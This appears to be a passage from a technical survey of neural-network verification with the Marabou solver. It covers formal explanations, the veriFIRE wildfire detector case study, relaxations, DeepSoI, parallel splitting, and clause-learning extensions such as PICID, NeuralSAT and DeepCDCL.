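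Suppose the small example network raises an alarm when y is at least 1.5, and the input is (1, 0), where y = 2. The first query fixes x1 = 1, lets x2 vary, and requires y < 1.5. It is UNSAT because y equals 2 for every allowed x2. The second query lets x1 vary as well and is SAT, for instance at (0, 0). The explanation of the alarm is therefore x1 alone.

No single feature can be dropped from the finished explanation, although testing the features in a different order might have led to a smaller one. If the solver times out on a feature, the procedure keeps that feature fixed, so the explanation is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

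These queries need no special constraints, since a feature can be fixed by giving it equal lower and upper bounds. The difficulty is that there are so many of them. A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, like those in the VeriX benchmarks that Wu and colleagues ran, needs about one query for each of its 784 pixels. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents a successor, VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time. According to Wu and colleagues, researchers have also used similar methods built on Marabou to explain the decisions of language-processing networks and robot controllers.

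The guarantee holds only within the range chosen for the released features. If that range lets each released pixel change only slightly, a larger change might still alter the prediction. A sufficient explanation also doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

### The veriFIRE wildfire detector

Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University are trying to verify an airborne system that detects wildfires early. One network picks out suspicious regions in infrared images, and a second scores each region. The system raises an alert if a score exceeds a threshold. Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022) noted in *veriFIRE* that potential customers had little interest in ordinary local robustness. The customers wanted a guarantee that if the system detects a small fire, it also detects a stronger one in the same scene.

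*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) reports verification results for the second network, which has 92,481 parameters and takes two infrared images of 25 × 25 pixels. All the queries ran on α,β-CROWN, although Isac lists the project among Marabou's applications and Katz, one of Marabou's developers, is a co-author.

The first property says that a stronger fire should not lower the score. The system's simulator creates test images by adding a fire signal t to a real background b. The researchers put this step into the network as an extra linear layer with a single input, the intensity s:

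L(s) = b + s·t.

The solver then searches for an s between 1 and 2 at which the score is lower than the baseline, which is the score at s = 1. It therefore has one number to vary instead of 1,250 pixel values. The inequality has to be strict because s = 1 would otherwise count as a solution.

Of 2,011 queries, 1,134 (56%) were UNSAT and 877 (44%) were SAT, and they took 226 seconds on average. A SAT result means that the score fell, but the fall may be tiny and the score may still be above the alert threshold. An UNSAT result means only that the score is never below its value at s = 1 at any of the intensities compared, so it could still rise and then fall back as far as that value. The 2022 definition was stricter because it compared every pair of intensities.

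A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and each sensor spreads its light differently over the neighbouring pixels. The second property requires the score to stay above the alert threshold for every allowed position, blur width and intensity. The manufacturer's blur function is too complicated for current verifiers, so the researchers trained a second network with 18,521 parameters to imitate it and connected its output to the detector.

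These queries were much harder, although they had only four inputs. The paper reports 548 UNSAT results, 212 SAT results and 1,251 timeouts, with a limit of four hours per query on a GPU. These total 2,011, but the paper also describes the blur experiment as using 1,698 images and does not explain the difference. Counterexamples took 44 seconds on average, and proofs took more than two hours.

The 548 proofs apply to the network that imitates the blur function, not to the function itself. The imitation's error was below the sensor's noise on validation data, but nobody has proven a bound on the error for all inputs, and the researchers leave verifying this network to future work. The results also don't cover backgrounds outside the sample or the first network, which could miss a fire before the second one receives an image.

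Both properties fit in standard ONNX and VNN-LIB files because the researchers built the fire signal and the blur into the model. The approach therefore works with any verifier that supports the model's layers, but it needs a separate model file for each background.

### Hidden neurons, other arithmetic and generated images

An activation pattern specifies the phases of certain ReLUs. In the small example network, the pattern in which both ReLUs are inactive forces y to be 0. For larger networks, researchers had observed that certain patterns seem to always occur with the same prediction. Wu and colleagues report that Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove this in some cases. To require that a ReLU is active, the user sets the lower bound of its input to zero. This is easy in Marabou's Python interface but impossible in VNN-LIB 1.0, which can't refer to hidden neurons.

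Binarised networks replace the ReLU with the sign function, which outputs only 1 or −1. Marabou supports this function and can split on its two cases much as it does for a ReLU. Quantised networks use integers instead of floating-point numbers to save memory and energy. Huang and colleagues verified these networks with Marabou by adding constraints for rounding and for clipping values to a range. They had to enter these constraints by hand because platforms such as PyTorch did not save quantised models in standard ONNX. Marabou's proof certificates cover the sign function but, as of version 2.0, not rounding or clipping.

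Some changes to an image, such as uniform haze or a shift in brightness, can be written as linear constraints on the pixels. For changes too complex for this, such as a change in the weather, researchers train a generative model to produce the altered images and connect it to the classifier. The solver then searches for a setting of the generator, within given limits, that changes the classifier's prediction. Marabou's Python interface can load both networks and link their variables. An UNSAT verdict covers only images the generator can produce, so its value for real fog or snow depends on how realistic those images are.

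## How Marabou decides a query

In Marabou's basic loop, as Isac describes it, an LP solver first looks for values that satisfy the linear part of the query, which is easier to solve than the whole. If there are none, the query is UNSAT. If the solver finds some, Marabou checks whether they also satisfy the activation functions. If they do, they are a counterexample. If not, Marabou splits the query into subqueries and repeats the process on each. The original query is UNSAT only if every subquery is.

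A query with n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^n subqueries, and most of Marabou's other components are meant to keep the number far below that. The query y ≥ 2.5 on the small example network shows how they work.

### Equations, bounds and preprocessing

Marabou stores a query as linear equations, bounds on the variables, and activation constraints. The example becomes:

b1 = x1 + x2, b2 = x1 − x2, y = f1 + f2,

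−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, y ≥ 2.5,

f1 = ReLU(b1), f2 = ReLU(b2).

Each ReLU has separate variables for its input b and its output f, so the solver can temporarily work with values where f does not equal ReLU(b). The output condition becomes another bound.

The preprocessor then simplifies the query. It passes bounds back and forth between all the constraints, removes constant variables, and merges variables that must be equal. If the bounds determine a ReLU's phase, the ReLU becomes a linear equation and needs no case split. *Marabou 2.0* reports that a better data structure made this bound propagation about 60 times faster than in the first version, where it could take up much of the running time.

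Preprocessing alone can settle a query as small as the example. Since f2 is at most 2 and y must be at least 2.5, f1 must be at least 0.5, so the first ReLU is active. By the same argument, the second is active too. Then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so the query is UNSAT. This reasoning usually achieves much less on a large network, where an output condition limits the sum of many neurons, so it barely constrains any one of them.

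Suppose Marabou had not found this shortcut and had only the bounds that follow from the inputs, with b1 and b2 in [−2, 2] and f1 and f2 in [0, 2].

### The triangle relaxation

A linear program can't express a ReLU exactly, but it can enclose one. If the input b lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the output f satisfies three linear inequalities:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b and f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of f against b, these inequalities describe a triangle. Its two lower edges are the ReLU, and its upper edge is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The relaxation comes from *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) and is also called the Planet relaxation, after Ehlers's solver. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes that it is tighter than the relaxation in Reluplex.

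In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper edge is f ≤ b/2 + 1. Adding the two upper edges gives

y ≤ (b1 + b2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This is better than the interval bound of 4, but it can't exclude y ≥ 2.5. At the input (1, 0), b1 and b2 both equal 1, and the relaxation allows f1 = f2 = 1.5 and so y = 3, while the network's output is 2. The bound is loose because, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains, the relaxation encloses each ReLU separately. If the threshold were 3.5, the relaxation would prove the query UNSAT without a case split.

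### What the network-level reasoner adds

The simplex method, which solves the linear programs, works only with a list of equations and bounds. A separate component, the network-level reasoner, keeps track of the layers and uses them to tighten the bounds. By default it runs an analysis known as DeepPoly or CROWN, which bounds each neuron by a linear expression in earlier neurons and substitutes these expressions into one another until only the inputs remain. In the example, this produces y ≤ x1 + 2 without solving a linear program. This bound is tighter than the interval bound because x2 cancels out.

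Marabou 2.0 has seven such analyses. Interval propagation, symbolic propagation and DeepPoly/CROWN need no other software. The remaining four call an external solver:

- LP-based tightening, which finds a neuron's bounds by solving linear programs.
- MILP-based tightening, which does the same with an exact encoding of the ReLUs.
- Forward-backward analysis, which also passes information from the output condition back towards the inputs.
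- Iterative propagation, which assumes one phase of a ReLU and tries briefly to refute it. If it succeeds, the ReLU must be in the other phase.

Iterative propagation would solve the example. If f1 is inactive, y is at most 2, so f1 must be active. The same test shows that f2 must be active. With both active, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

The reasoner runs again after every case split, because fixing one ReLU often tightens the bounds of others. It also works on queries that a user has entered constraint by constraint, such as those for the Decima scheduler or for several linked copies of a robot's controller, if Marabou can infer the layers from the constraints. Otherwise, the search proceeds without the reasoner's bounds.

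### Lazy splitting

General SMT solvers usually follow a scheme called DPLL(T), in which a Boolean engine picks the cases and a theory solver checks the arithmetic. (The letters DPLL are the initials of the four people behind the Boolean algorithm, and T stands for "theory".)

The drawback is that the Boolean engine has to choose a phase for every ReLU. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues note that the number of subproblems then grows exponentially in practice as well as in theory. They therefore made the ReLU part of the theory solver's theory. The theory solver receives all the ReLUs at once and tries to satisfy them without the Boolean engine, which splits a ReLU into cases only when the theory solver can't make progress on it.

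Lazy splitting saves work in two ways. The solver may find values that fit a ReLU without deciding its phase, and splits on other ReLUs may tighten the bounds enough to determine its phase. Marabou still splits lazily, but it now uses a different method to find values between splits.

### Simplex and Reluplex's repairs

The simplex method keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. To correct such a variable, the method moves it to an allowed value and changes another variable in the same equation so that the equation still holds. This can push the other variable out of bounds, and the method must then correct that one too. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can move in the direction needed to correct it, the linear constraints have no solution.

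Reluplex extends this to ReLUs. When all the bounds hold but some f differs from ReLU(b), it changes either f or b so that they match, and then corrects any bounds this has broken. With the threshold lowered to 1.5, a run on the example could go as follows, with every value starting at 0:

| Change | x1 | x2 | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
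| Raise y, f1 absorbs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | f1 should be 0 |
| Raise b1, x1 absorbs | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1, x2 absorbs | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | f2 should be 0.5 |
| Raise f2, f1 absorbs | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | f1 should be 1.5 |
| Raise f1, y absorbs | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Nothing |

The input (1, 0.5) is a counterexample with output 2, and Reluplex has found it without a single case split.

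At the original threshold of 2.5, the repairs can repeat in a loop. The solver may arrive at the input (1, 1) with b1 = f1 = 2, b2 = 0 and f2 = 0.5. Every value is correct except f2, which should be 0. Setting it to 0 lowers y to 2, below its bound. Since f1 is already at its maximum, the only way to bring y back to 2.5 is to raise f2 to 0.5 again.

To break such cycles, Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on the ReLU when the count reaches a limit. Katz and colleagues report a limit of 5, which they chose by experiment. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) gives the original limit as 20 and lowers it to 1 for networks with at most ten inputs. Splitting almost immediately worked better on those networks, so repairs evidently helped little there.

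### DeepSoI

Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, and a repair can undo earlier progress. The current default procedure, DeepSoI, measures the total error of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce it to zero without ever leaving the triangle relaxation. It comes from Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*. The cost is

the sum over all ReLUs of min(f − b, f).

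For an active ReLU, f should equal b, so the error is f − b. For an inactive one, f should be 0, so the error is f. The cost uses the smaller error. Inside the triangle, neither error can be negative, and the smaller one is zero only if f = ReLU(b). A point of the relaxation is therefore a real counterexample exactly when its cost is zero.

An LP solver can't minimise this cost directly, because taking the smaller of two terms is not a linear operation. DeepSoI therefore chooses one of the two terms for each ReLU. The cost is then linear, and the LP solver can find its minimum. The example has four such choices:

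| f1 treated as | f2 treated as | Cost | Smallest cost with y ≥ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | y − 2·x1 | 0.5 |
| active | inactive | y − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | y − x1 + x2 | 0.5 |
| inactive | inactive | y | 2.5 |

The cost never falls below 0.5, so there is no counterexample. With 300 ReLUs, however, there would be 2^300 rows to check, so DeepSoI samples them with a random walk, using Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with the phases suggested by the first LP solution, switches the term for a randomly chosen ReLU, and solves the new linear program. It always accepts the switch if the cost does not rise. If the cost rises by Δ, it accepts the switch with probability e^(−βΔ), which lets the walk leave a choice that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wu and colleagues set β to 10, so in the example DeepSoI would accept a switch that raised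 the cost from 0.5 to 2.5 with a probability of about two in a billion.

With the threshold at 1.5, the walk can succeed quickly. Suppose the first LP solution is x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0 and f1 = f2 = 0.75, which the relaxation allows. Both b1 and b2 are negative, so DeepSoI treats both ReLUs as inactive. The cost is then y, which can't go below 1.5. If DeepSoI treats f1 as active instead, the cost becomes y − b1, which can fall to zero, for example at the input (0.75, 0.75). The network's real output there is 1.5, so this input is a counterexample.

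If a counterexample exists, the probability that the walk has found it approaches 1 as the walk gets longer, but there is no guarantee about how long that takes. DeepSoI therefore stops after a set number of rejected switches, which was two in most of the experiments, and Marabou then splits on a ReLU. It picks the ReLU whose switches have recently changed the cost the most. This measure is unreliable at the beginning, so the first few levels of splits follow a fixed order.

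The DeepSoI paper tested the method on 990 queries about image classifiers and a taxiing aircraft, with one thread and an hour for each. A search that solved only the relaxation between splits settled 463. Adding DeepSoI, with the same rule for choosing splits, raised this to 711, and choosing splits by their effect on the cost raised it to 730. All these configurations started from the same DeepPoly bounds, so better starting bounds can't explain the gain. A simpler greedy search in place of the Markov chain settled 721, which suggests that the cost function matters much more than how it is minimised. These runs used Gurobi for the linear programs, so results may differ with Marabou's own simplex engine.

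The best length for the walk depends on whether the query is SAT or UNSAT. In a separate experiment on 360 queries with Marabou's own engine, allowing six rejections instead of one raised the number of SAT answers from 192 to 207, while UNSAT answers fell from 91 to 89. On the UNSAT queries that every setting solved, allowing four rejections cut the average number of search states from 12,948 to 5,586, but each state took longer, so the average time rose from 98 to 108 seconds.

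DeepSoI can also find counterexamples that adversarial attacks miss. Wu and colleagues took 120 cases in which AutoAttack, a strong collection of such attacks, had found a small change to an image that altered its classification. They used DeepSoI to look for a smaller change with the same effect. It found one in 53% of the cases, and these changes were 26% smaller on average.

### The search tree of the example

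Suppose DeepSoI gives up on the query y ≥ 2.5 before it has tried all four choices. Marabou then splits, first on f1 and later on f2:

```
y >= 2.5              relaxation allows y up to 3, split on f1
|
+-- f1 inactive       y is at most 2: UNSAT
|
+-- f1 active         relaxation allows y up to 3, split on f2
    |
    +-- f2 active     y = 2*x1, at most 2: UNSAT
    |
    +-- f2 inactive   y = x1 + x2, at most 2: UNSAT
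```

If f1 is inactive, y equals f2, which is at most 2. If f1 is active, f1 equals b1, but f2 still has only its triangle:

y ≤ b1 + b2/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

The relaxation reaches 3 at (1, 1), where it allows f2 = 1 although the true value is 0. Marabou therefore has to fix f2 as well. No ReLU is then left to relax, and y is at most 2 in both cases.

The tree has three UNSAT leaves, one fewer than the number of phase combinations, because the case with f1 inactive didn't need a split on f2. In a large network, a contradiction near the top of the tree can likewise rule out an enormous number of combinations.

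Whenever Marabou reaches an UNSAT leaf, it backtracks by restoring the state from before the latest split and trying the other phase. Solvers with clause learning, such as *PICID* (2025), also record which phases caused the contradiction so they can avoid repeating it elsewhere. The order of the two phases makes little difference if the query is UNSAT, because the solver has to rule out both. If the query is SAT, trying the right phase first can end the search early.

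### Why a split is only a change of bounds

Making a ReLU active by adding the equation f = b would take a lot of computation, because the solver would have to recompute the table that holds the simplex method's equations. It would also have to save the old table for backtracking.

Marabou 2.0 avoids this by introducing an extra variable for each ReLU during preprocessing:

a = f − b, with a ≥ 0.

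Marabou can now make the ReLU active by setting the upper bound of a to 0, or inactive by setting the upper bound of f to 0, without changing the equations. The variables a and f are also the two error terms in DeepSoI's cost. DeepSoI tries to reduce one of them to zero, while a split forces it to be zero.

To backtrack, Marabou only has to restore the old bounds and phases. It stores them in data structures with one numbered level for each nested split, and these return to their earlier contents when the search moves back up a level. Wu and colleagues report in *Marabou 2.0* that avoiding new equations cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half and reduced memory use considerably.

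### Running on several processors

The branches of the search tree are independent, so several processors can work on them at once. In split-and-conquer mode, Marabou divides the query into parts and gives each part a time limit. If a part runs out of time, Marabou divides it again and gives the new parts a longer limit. Marabou returns SAT as soon as it finds one part SAT, and UNSAT once it has found every part UNSAT.

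In their 2020 experiments, Wu and colleagues started with one part per processor, divided unfinished parts into four, and raised the time limit by half with each division. Every timeout wastes the work done on that part, but they proved that if each division creates N parts and the search starts with at least N, fewer than one in N attempts on an UNSAT query can time out, or fewer than a quarter when N = 4.

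Marabou can divide a query by cutting the range of an input or by fixing the phase of a ReLU. The 2020 experiments compared both, using eight cores, with an undivided search on one processor. Each query had an hour, and these are the numbers of queries settled:

| Networks | Number of inputs | Queries | One processor, undivided | Eight cores, dividing inputs | Eight cores, dividing ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
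| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

On the image networks, dividing the inputs and using eight cores did worse than using one core without dividing. Halving the range of a single pixel barely changes the bounds inside the network, so each part is almost as hard to solve as the original query. Marabou 2.0 therefore divides the inputs by default only if there are at most ten, and otherwise divides on the activation functions. The experiments used the older Reluplex procedure, but the reasoning about pixels doesn't depend on which procedure solves the parts.

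The choice of ReLU also matters. Suppose one split produces parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another produces parts that take 150 and 160 seconds. The total is the same, but with two processors the first split takes 300 seconds and the second 160. To find balanced splits without solving the parts, Wu and colleagues use a quantity they call polarity:

p = (u + l)/(u − l),

where l and u are the bounds on the ReLU's input. A polarity near 0 suggests a balanced split. Both ReLUs in the example have polarity 0. If the bounds were −1 and 9, the polarity would be 0.8. The inactive case would then cover only a small range and probably be easy, while the active case would be nearly as hard as the original query.

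Split-and-conquer can use many more processors than a single computer has. Wu and colleagues ran five of the hardest UNSAT queries about ACAS Xu on a cloud service with up to 1,000 parallel workers. The speedup was proportional to the number of workers up to more than a hundred, and it levelled off only when the total time was down to a few minutes.

Marabou's other parallel mode is a portfolio, in which every processor works on the whole query with a different random seed to take advantage of the randomness in DeepSoI. It probably helps most on SAT queries, where the search ends as soon as one processor finds a solution, because an UNSAT proof still has to close every branch. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), Marabou's developers say they used split-and-conquer.

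### Sigmoid and tanh

Case splitting works for ReLUs because each phase is exactly linear. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−b)), and tanh are smooth S-shaped curves that no finite number of splits can turn into straight lines. Marabou can enclose such a curve between lines, but a solution to the resulting problem may be spurious, meaning that the real network doesn't produce it.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, tackled this problem because the image generators that stand in for changes in weather or lighting often end in a layer of sigmoids. Earlier verifiers enclosed each sigmoid once and made no further progress if the proof failed. Wu and colleagues instead used counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which repeats three steps:

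1. Solve the query with the enclosed curves. If it is UNSAT, the original query is UNSAT too.
2. If there is a solution, check it against the real curves. If it fits, it is a real counterexample.
3. If it is spurious, tighten the enclosure around that point and start again.

Suppose a sigmoid's input b lies between 0 and 4, and the query requires b = 2 and an output of at most 0.8. Over this range the curve lies above the straight line from (0, 0.5) to (4, 0.982). That line passes through 0.741 at b = 2, so the enclosure allows an output of 0.75. The sigmoid's true value there is 0.881, so this solution is spurious. Replacing the line with two shorter ones that meet the curve at b = 2 raises the lower limit there to 0.881, above the allowed 0.8, so Marabou can return UNSAT.

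Enclosing every curve finely from the start would create far too many cases, so this approach adds detail only where a spurious solution has shown a need for it. But the loop may need more and more refinements and run out of time, so it lacks the completeness that case splitting gives for ReLUs.

As of version 2.0, the CEGAR mode supports only sigmoid and tanh. For softmax and products of two variables, Marabou can compute bounds but can't split or refine. A query that contains either may therefore end without a verdict.

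### How much faster version 2.0 is

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications: loops in the robot's navigation policy, haze on images of traffic signs, activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks, and VeriX explanations. Each run had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and an hour of processor time, and Marabou 2.0 ran without external solvers.

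The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries (57%) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35%). Its median peak memory was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version. For one SAT query about loops, the time fell from 1,763 seconds to 0.5. On five other loop queries, the early version had no verdict after an hour, while the new one proved each UNSAT in 6 to 14 minutes.

The early version was sometimes faster, particularly on SAT queries that it happened to solve almost at once. It solved one of these in 0.4 seconds, while Marabou 2.0 took nearly 36 seconds. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of DeepSoI, the DeepPoly bounds and the changes to the simplex engine, since all of them differ between the two versions.

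This experiment included no other solvers, so it can't show whether Marabou is faster or slower than they are. The queries came from Marabou's own applications, and running on a single core without a GPU would have put tools designed for GPUs at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a considerable gap between Marabou and GPU-based solvers such as α,β-CROWN on competition benchmarks, especially for larger networks.

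## Learning from failed branches and reusing the results

Marabou's search closes branches one at a time and doesn't record why each failed. If the same few ReLUs cause a contradiction in many parts of the tree, Marabou has to find it again in each part. SAT solvers, which decide purely Boolean formulas, avoid this with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). After every failure, a CDCL solver works out which of its guesses caused it and adds a conflict clause, a rule that forbids that combination of guesses for the rest of the search.

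### How SAT solvers learn clauses

A SAT solver guesses the value of one variable, uses the clauses to work out which other values follow, and repeats this until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example that amounts to these four clauses:

1. a is false or b is true.
2. a is false, c is true or e is true.
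3. b is false or d is true.
4. c is false or d is false.

Suppose the solver's third guess was that e is false, and its sixth is that a is true. Clause 1 then makes b true, clause 3 makes d true, and clause 2 makes c true, which violates clause 4. To find the reason, the solver traces c and d back to the guesses behind them. The value of c followed from a and e, and the value of d followed from b, which followed from a. The contradiction therefore needs only a true and e false, and the solver learns a new clause:

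a is false or e is true.

The fourth and fifth guesses did not contribute to the failure. The solver discards them along with the sixth, returns to the point just after the third guess, and uses the new clause to set a to false. SAT solvers also sometimes restart. They drop all their guesses but keep the learned clauses, so they can guess in a different order without repeating old failures.

### Why clauses are harder to learn for networks

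A solver for neural networks can treat the phase of each ReLU as a Boolean variable. At the start, however, its only clauses are that every ReLU is active or inactive, so there is no chain of clauses to trace back. The contradictions come from the arithmetic, and the solver can't tell which of the fixed phases were responsible just from knowing that a linear program has no solution.

The simplest clause forbids the whole combination of phases on the failed branch. Suppose the search on y ≥ 2.5 first makes f1 active and then f2 inactive, and this branch fails. The clause is then "f1 is inactive or f2 is active". It is correct, but it doesn't help a search that works through the tree in order, because such a search never returns to a closed branch.

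To learn a shorter clause, the solver must identify which phase choices caused the failure. With f2 inactive, y equals f1, which is at most 2 whatever its phase. The inactive phase of f2 is therefore enough to cause the failure, and the learned clause is "f2 is active". The solver can return to the root of the tree and fix f2 as active for the whole search.

A clause that names k phases excludes one in 2^k of all phase combinations. If the solver had fixed ten other ReLUs before f1 and f2, the trivial clause would name 12 phases and exclude one of 4,096 combinations, while the clause "f2 is active" would exclude 2,048. In the example itself, the short clause doesn't shorten the search, because the solver still has to close two more branches, one with f1 active and one with f1 inactive, for a total of three, the same as without learning.

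### PICID: reasons from UNSAT proofs

PICID finds such reasons by examining the proofs that Marabou can produce for UNSAT results. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification*, combine Marabou with a SAT solver, CaDiCaL, which takes over the case splits:

1. CaDiCaL fixes the phase of a ReLU and passes this to Marabou.
2. Marabou tightens the bounds. If they determine the phases of other ReLUs, it reports these to CaDiCaL.
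3. If the linear constraints contradict each other, Marabou produces a proof. This is a list of weights, one for each equation, such that the weighted sum of the equations can't hold within the current bounds.
4. PICID checks which equations and bounds the proof uses, and which of those depend on a fixed phase.
5. It forbids that combination of phases in a new clause. CaDiCaL adds the clause and jumps back to an earlier point in the search.

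In the branch with f1 active and f2 inactive, the proof needs only one equation:

f1 + f2 − y = 0.

The query includes the bound y ≥ 2.5, and f2 ≤ 0 because f2 is inactive. Since f1 ≤ 2, the left side is at most 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 and can't be zero.

Marabou derived the bound f1 ≤ 2 from b1 ≤ 2, so PICID also checks the proof of this bound. Here b1 ≤ 2 follows from b1 = x1 + x2 and the input limits, without relying on any phase. PICID therefore learns "f2 is active".

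The same branch also has a less useful proof. It replaces f1 with b1, and b1 with x1 + x2, to get

x1 + x2 + f2 − y = 0,

whose left side is again at most −0.5. Replacing f1 with b1 is allowed only if f1 is active, so from this proof PICID would learn just the trivial clause. How good a clause is thus depends on which proof Marabou happens to find.

In their 2025 experiments, Isac and colleagues compared clause learning with a reduced version of Marabou. They switched off symbolic bound tightening and parallel search because neither could yet produce the proofs that clause learning needs. On 2,340 queries about robot controllers, learning cut the average time for an UNSAT answer from 8.3 to 2.3 seconds. On ACAS Xu, with 30 hours for each query, the reduced Marabou solved 175 of 180 queries and every version with learning solved all 180. On the queries that every version solved, the best version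 with learning cut the average time from 6,551 to 2,204 seconds.

A third experiment included the full version of Marabou and used queries about activation patterns. In the simplest 235 queries, the solvers looked for an input that fits a pattern associated with one class but that the network assigns to another. The solver with clause learning did worse on these than both the full Marabou and NeuralSAT, which also uses clause learning.

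Harder queries also required that the input not fit the patterns of one or two other classes. An input does not fit a pattern if at least one of the pattern's ReLUs has the opposite phase. This condition is a clause over phases, so CaDiCaL can use it directly. Isac and colleagues report that clause learning clearly improved performance on these queries. NeuralSAT solved many of them quickly, but only because it first runs an adversarial attack. With the attack switched off, all its runs timed out or ran out of memory.

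Every query so far had ended in SAT or a timeout. Isac and colleagues then repeated the hardest set with input bounds tight enough to make every query UNSAT. The full Marabou was the fastest on these, probably because its symbolic bounds work well on small input ranges. The evidence that clause learning beats the full Marabou is therefore limited to SAT queries with complicated conditions on the phases.

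### NeuralSAT: clauses with stronger bounds

Duong and colleagues built NeuralSAT on the DPLL(T) scheme of general SMT solvers. They argue that Reluplex lost clause learning and restarts by moving the ReLUs into the theory solver. NeuralSAT moves the ReLU phases back to the Boolean engine and uses better bounds to offset the larger number of cases.

Its theory solver first runs a linear program that contains the ReLUs with fixed phases and leaves out the others. If this has a solution, NeuralSAT uses the linear program to narrow the input ranges and then passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer. The bounds may rule out a violation, which is a conflict, or determine the phases of more ReLUs. A run on the example could go as follows:

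| Fixed phases | Upper bound on y | What NeuralSAT does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Guesses that f1 is inactive |
| f1 inactive | 2 | Learns "f1 is active" |
| f1 active | 3 | Guesses that f2 is inactive |
| f1 active, f2 inactive | 2 | Learns "f2 is active" |
| f1 active, f2 active | 2 | Returns UNSAT, as no guess is left to undo |

In the fourth row, NeuralSAT learns the same short clause as PICID, but for a different reason. It can leave out f1 because f1's phase followed from the clause learned in the second row, rather than from a guess. If NeuralSAT had begun by guessing that f1 is active, the clause would have included both ReLUs. In the run that Duong and colleagues work through, NeuralSAT treats all the current phases as the cause of a conflict and drops only those that follow from others. It doesn't examine which phases the bounds depended on, whereas PICID does so using its proofs.

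NeuralSAT restarts when it has processed a set number of search states, such as 300, or run for a set time, such as 50 seconds. It then splits on the ReLUs in a different order. Duong and colleagues point out that restarts would probably not help verifiers without clause learning, because such verifiers would keep nothing from the abandoned search.

They report that learning and restarts together increased the number of problems solved on one difficult benchmark by 53%. They also found that NeuralSAT performed much better than Marabou, but they made that comparison before Marabou 2.0 was published. The two solvers also compute bounds and choose splits differently, so clause learning may explain only part of the gap.

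### DeepCDCL: shortening clauses in the background

*DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also adds clause learning to Marabou, but it searches for the reason behind a conflict by solving further linear programs. Its method, elastic filtering, allows every fixed phase on the failed branch to be violated and looks for the smallest total violation that makes the constraints solvable. It then enforces the phase with the largest violation and repeats the process until the constraints again have no solution, at which point the enforced phases are the reason for the conflict.

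In the branch with f1 active and f2 inactive, the smallest total violation is 0.5. In that solution, f2 is 0.5 although it should be 0, and f1 stays active as required. Enforcing "f2 inactive" makes the constraints unsolvable at once, so the filter finds the same clause as PICID, "f2 is active".

Filtering each conflict during the search took too long. DeepCDCL therefore puts failed branches into a shared pool, where separate threads analyse the most recent ones while the search continues. Finished clauses go into another pool, and all solver threads collect them from there.

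In one example with a network of two layers of 256 ReLUs, Marabou explored 179 search states and DeepCDCL explored 17. DeepCDCL first learned that one ReLU, A, can't be active. It then learned that A can't be inactive while another ReLU, B, is active, so B has to be inactive. With B inactive, the bounds forced a third ReLU, C, to be inactive too. The next failed branch showed that A and C can't both be inactive, which left no possibilities.

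On ACAS Xu, DeepCDCL apparently solved 47 more UNSAT queries and 2 more SAT queries than Marabou. On networks that classify handwritten digits, it solved 4 more UNSAT queries but 6 fewer SAT queries. Liu and colleagues explain that Marabou's threads spread out over the search space, while DeepCDCL stays in a part without solutions until it has proved that the part contains none.

DeepCDCL also simplified Marabou's data structures for backtracking and limited how often the solver divides the input range. The paper doesn't test these changes separately, so these results don't isolate the effect of the clauses.

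### Reusing clauses in related queries

Many tasks require a series of similar queries about one network. For instance, a user looking for the largest radius at which a classifier is robust tries one radius after another. Verifiers normally start each query from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the clauses from earlier queries and determines when a later query can use them.

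A query q2 refines a query q1 if both concern the same network and

inputs allowed by q2 ⊆ inputs allowed by q1,

outputs sought by q2 ⊆ outputs sought by q1.

Every clause learned for q1 then also holds for q2. If some input satisfied q2 with a forbidden combination of phases, it would also satisfy q1 with that combination, which the solver has already shown to be impossible.

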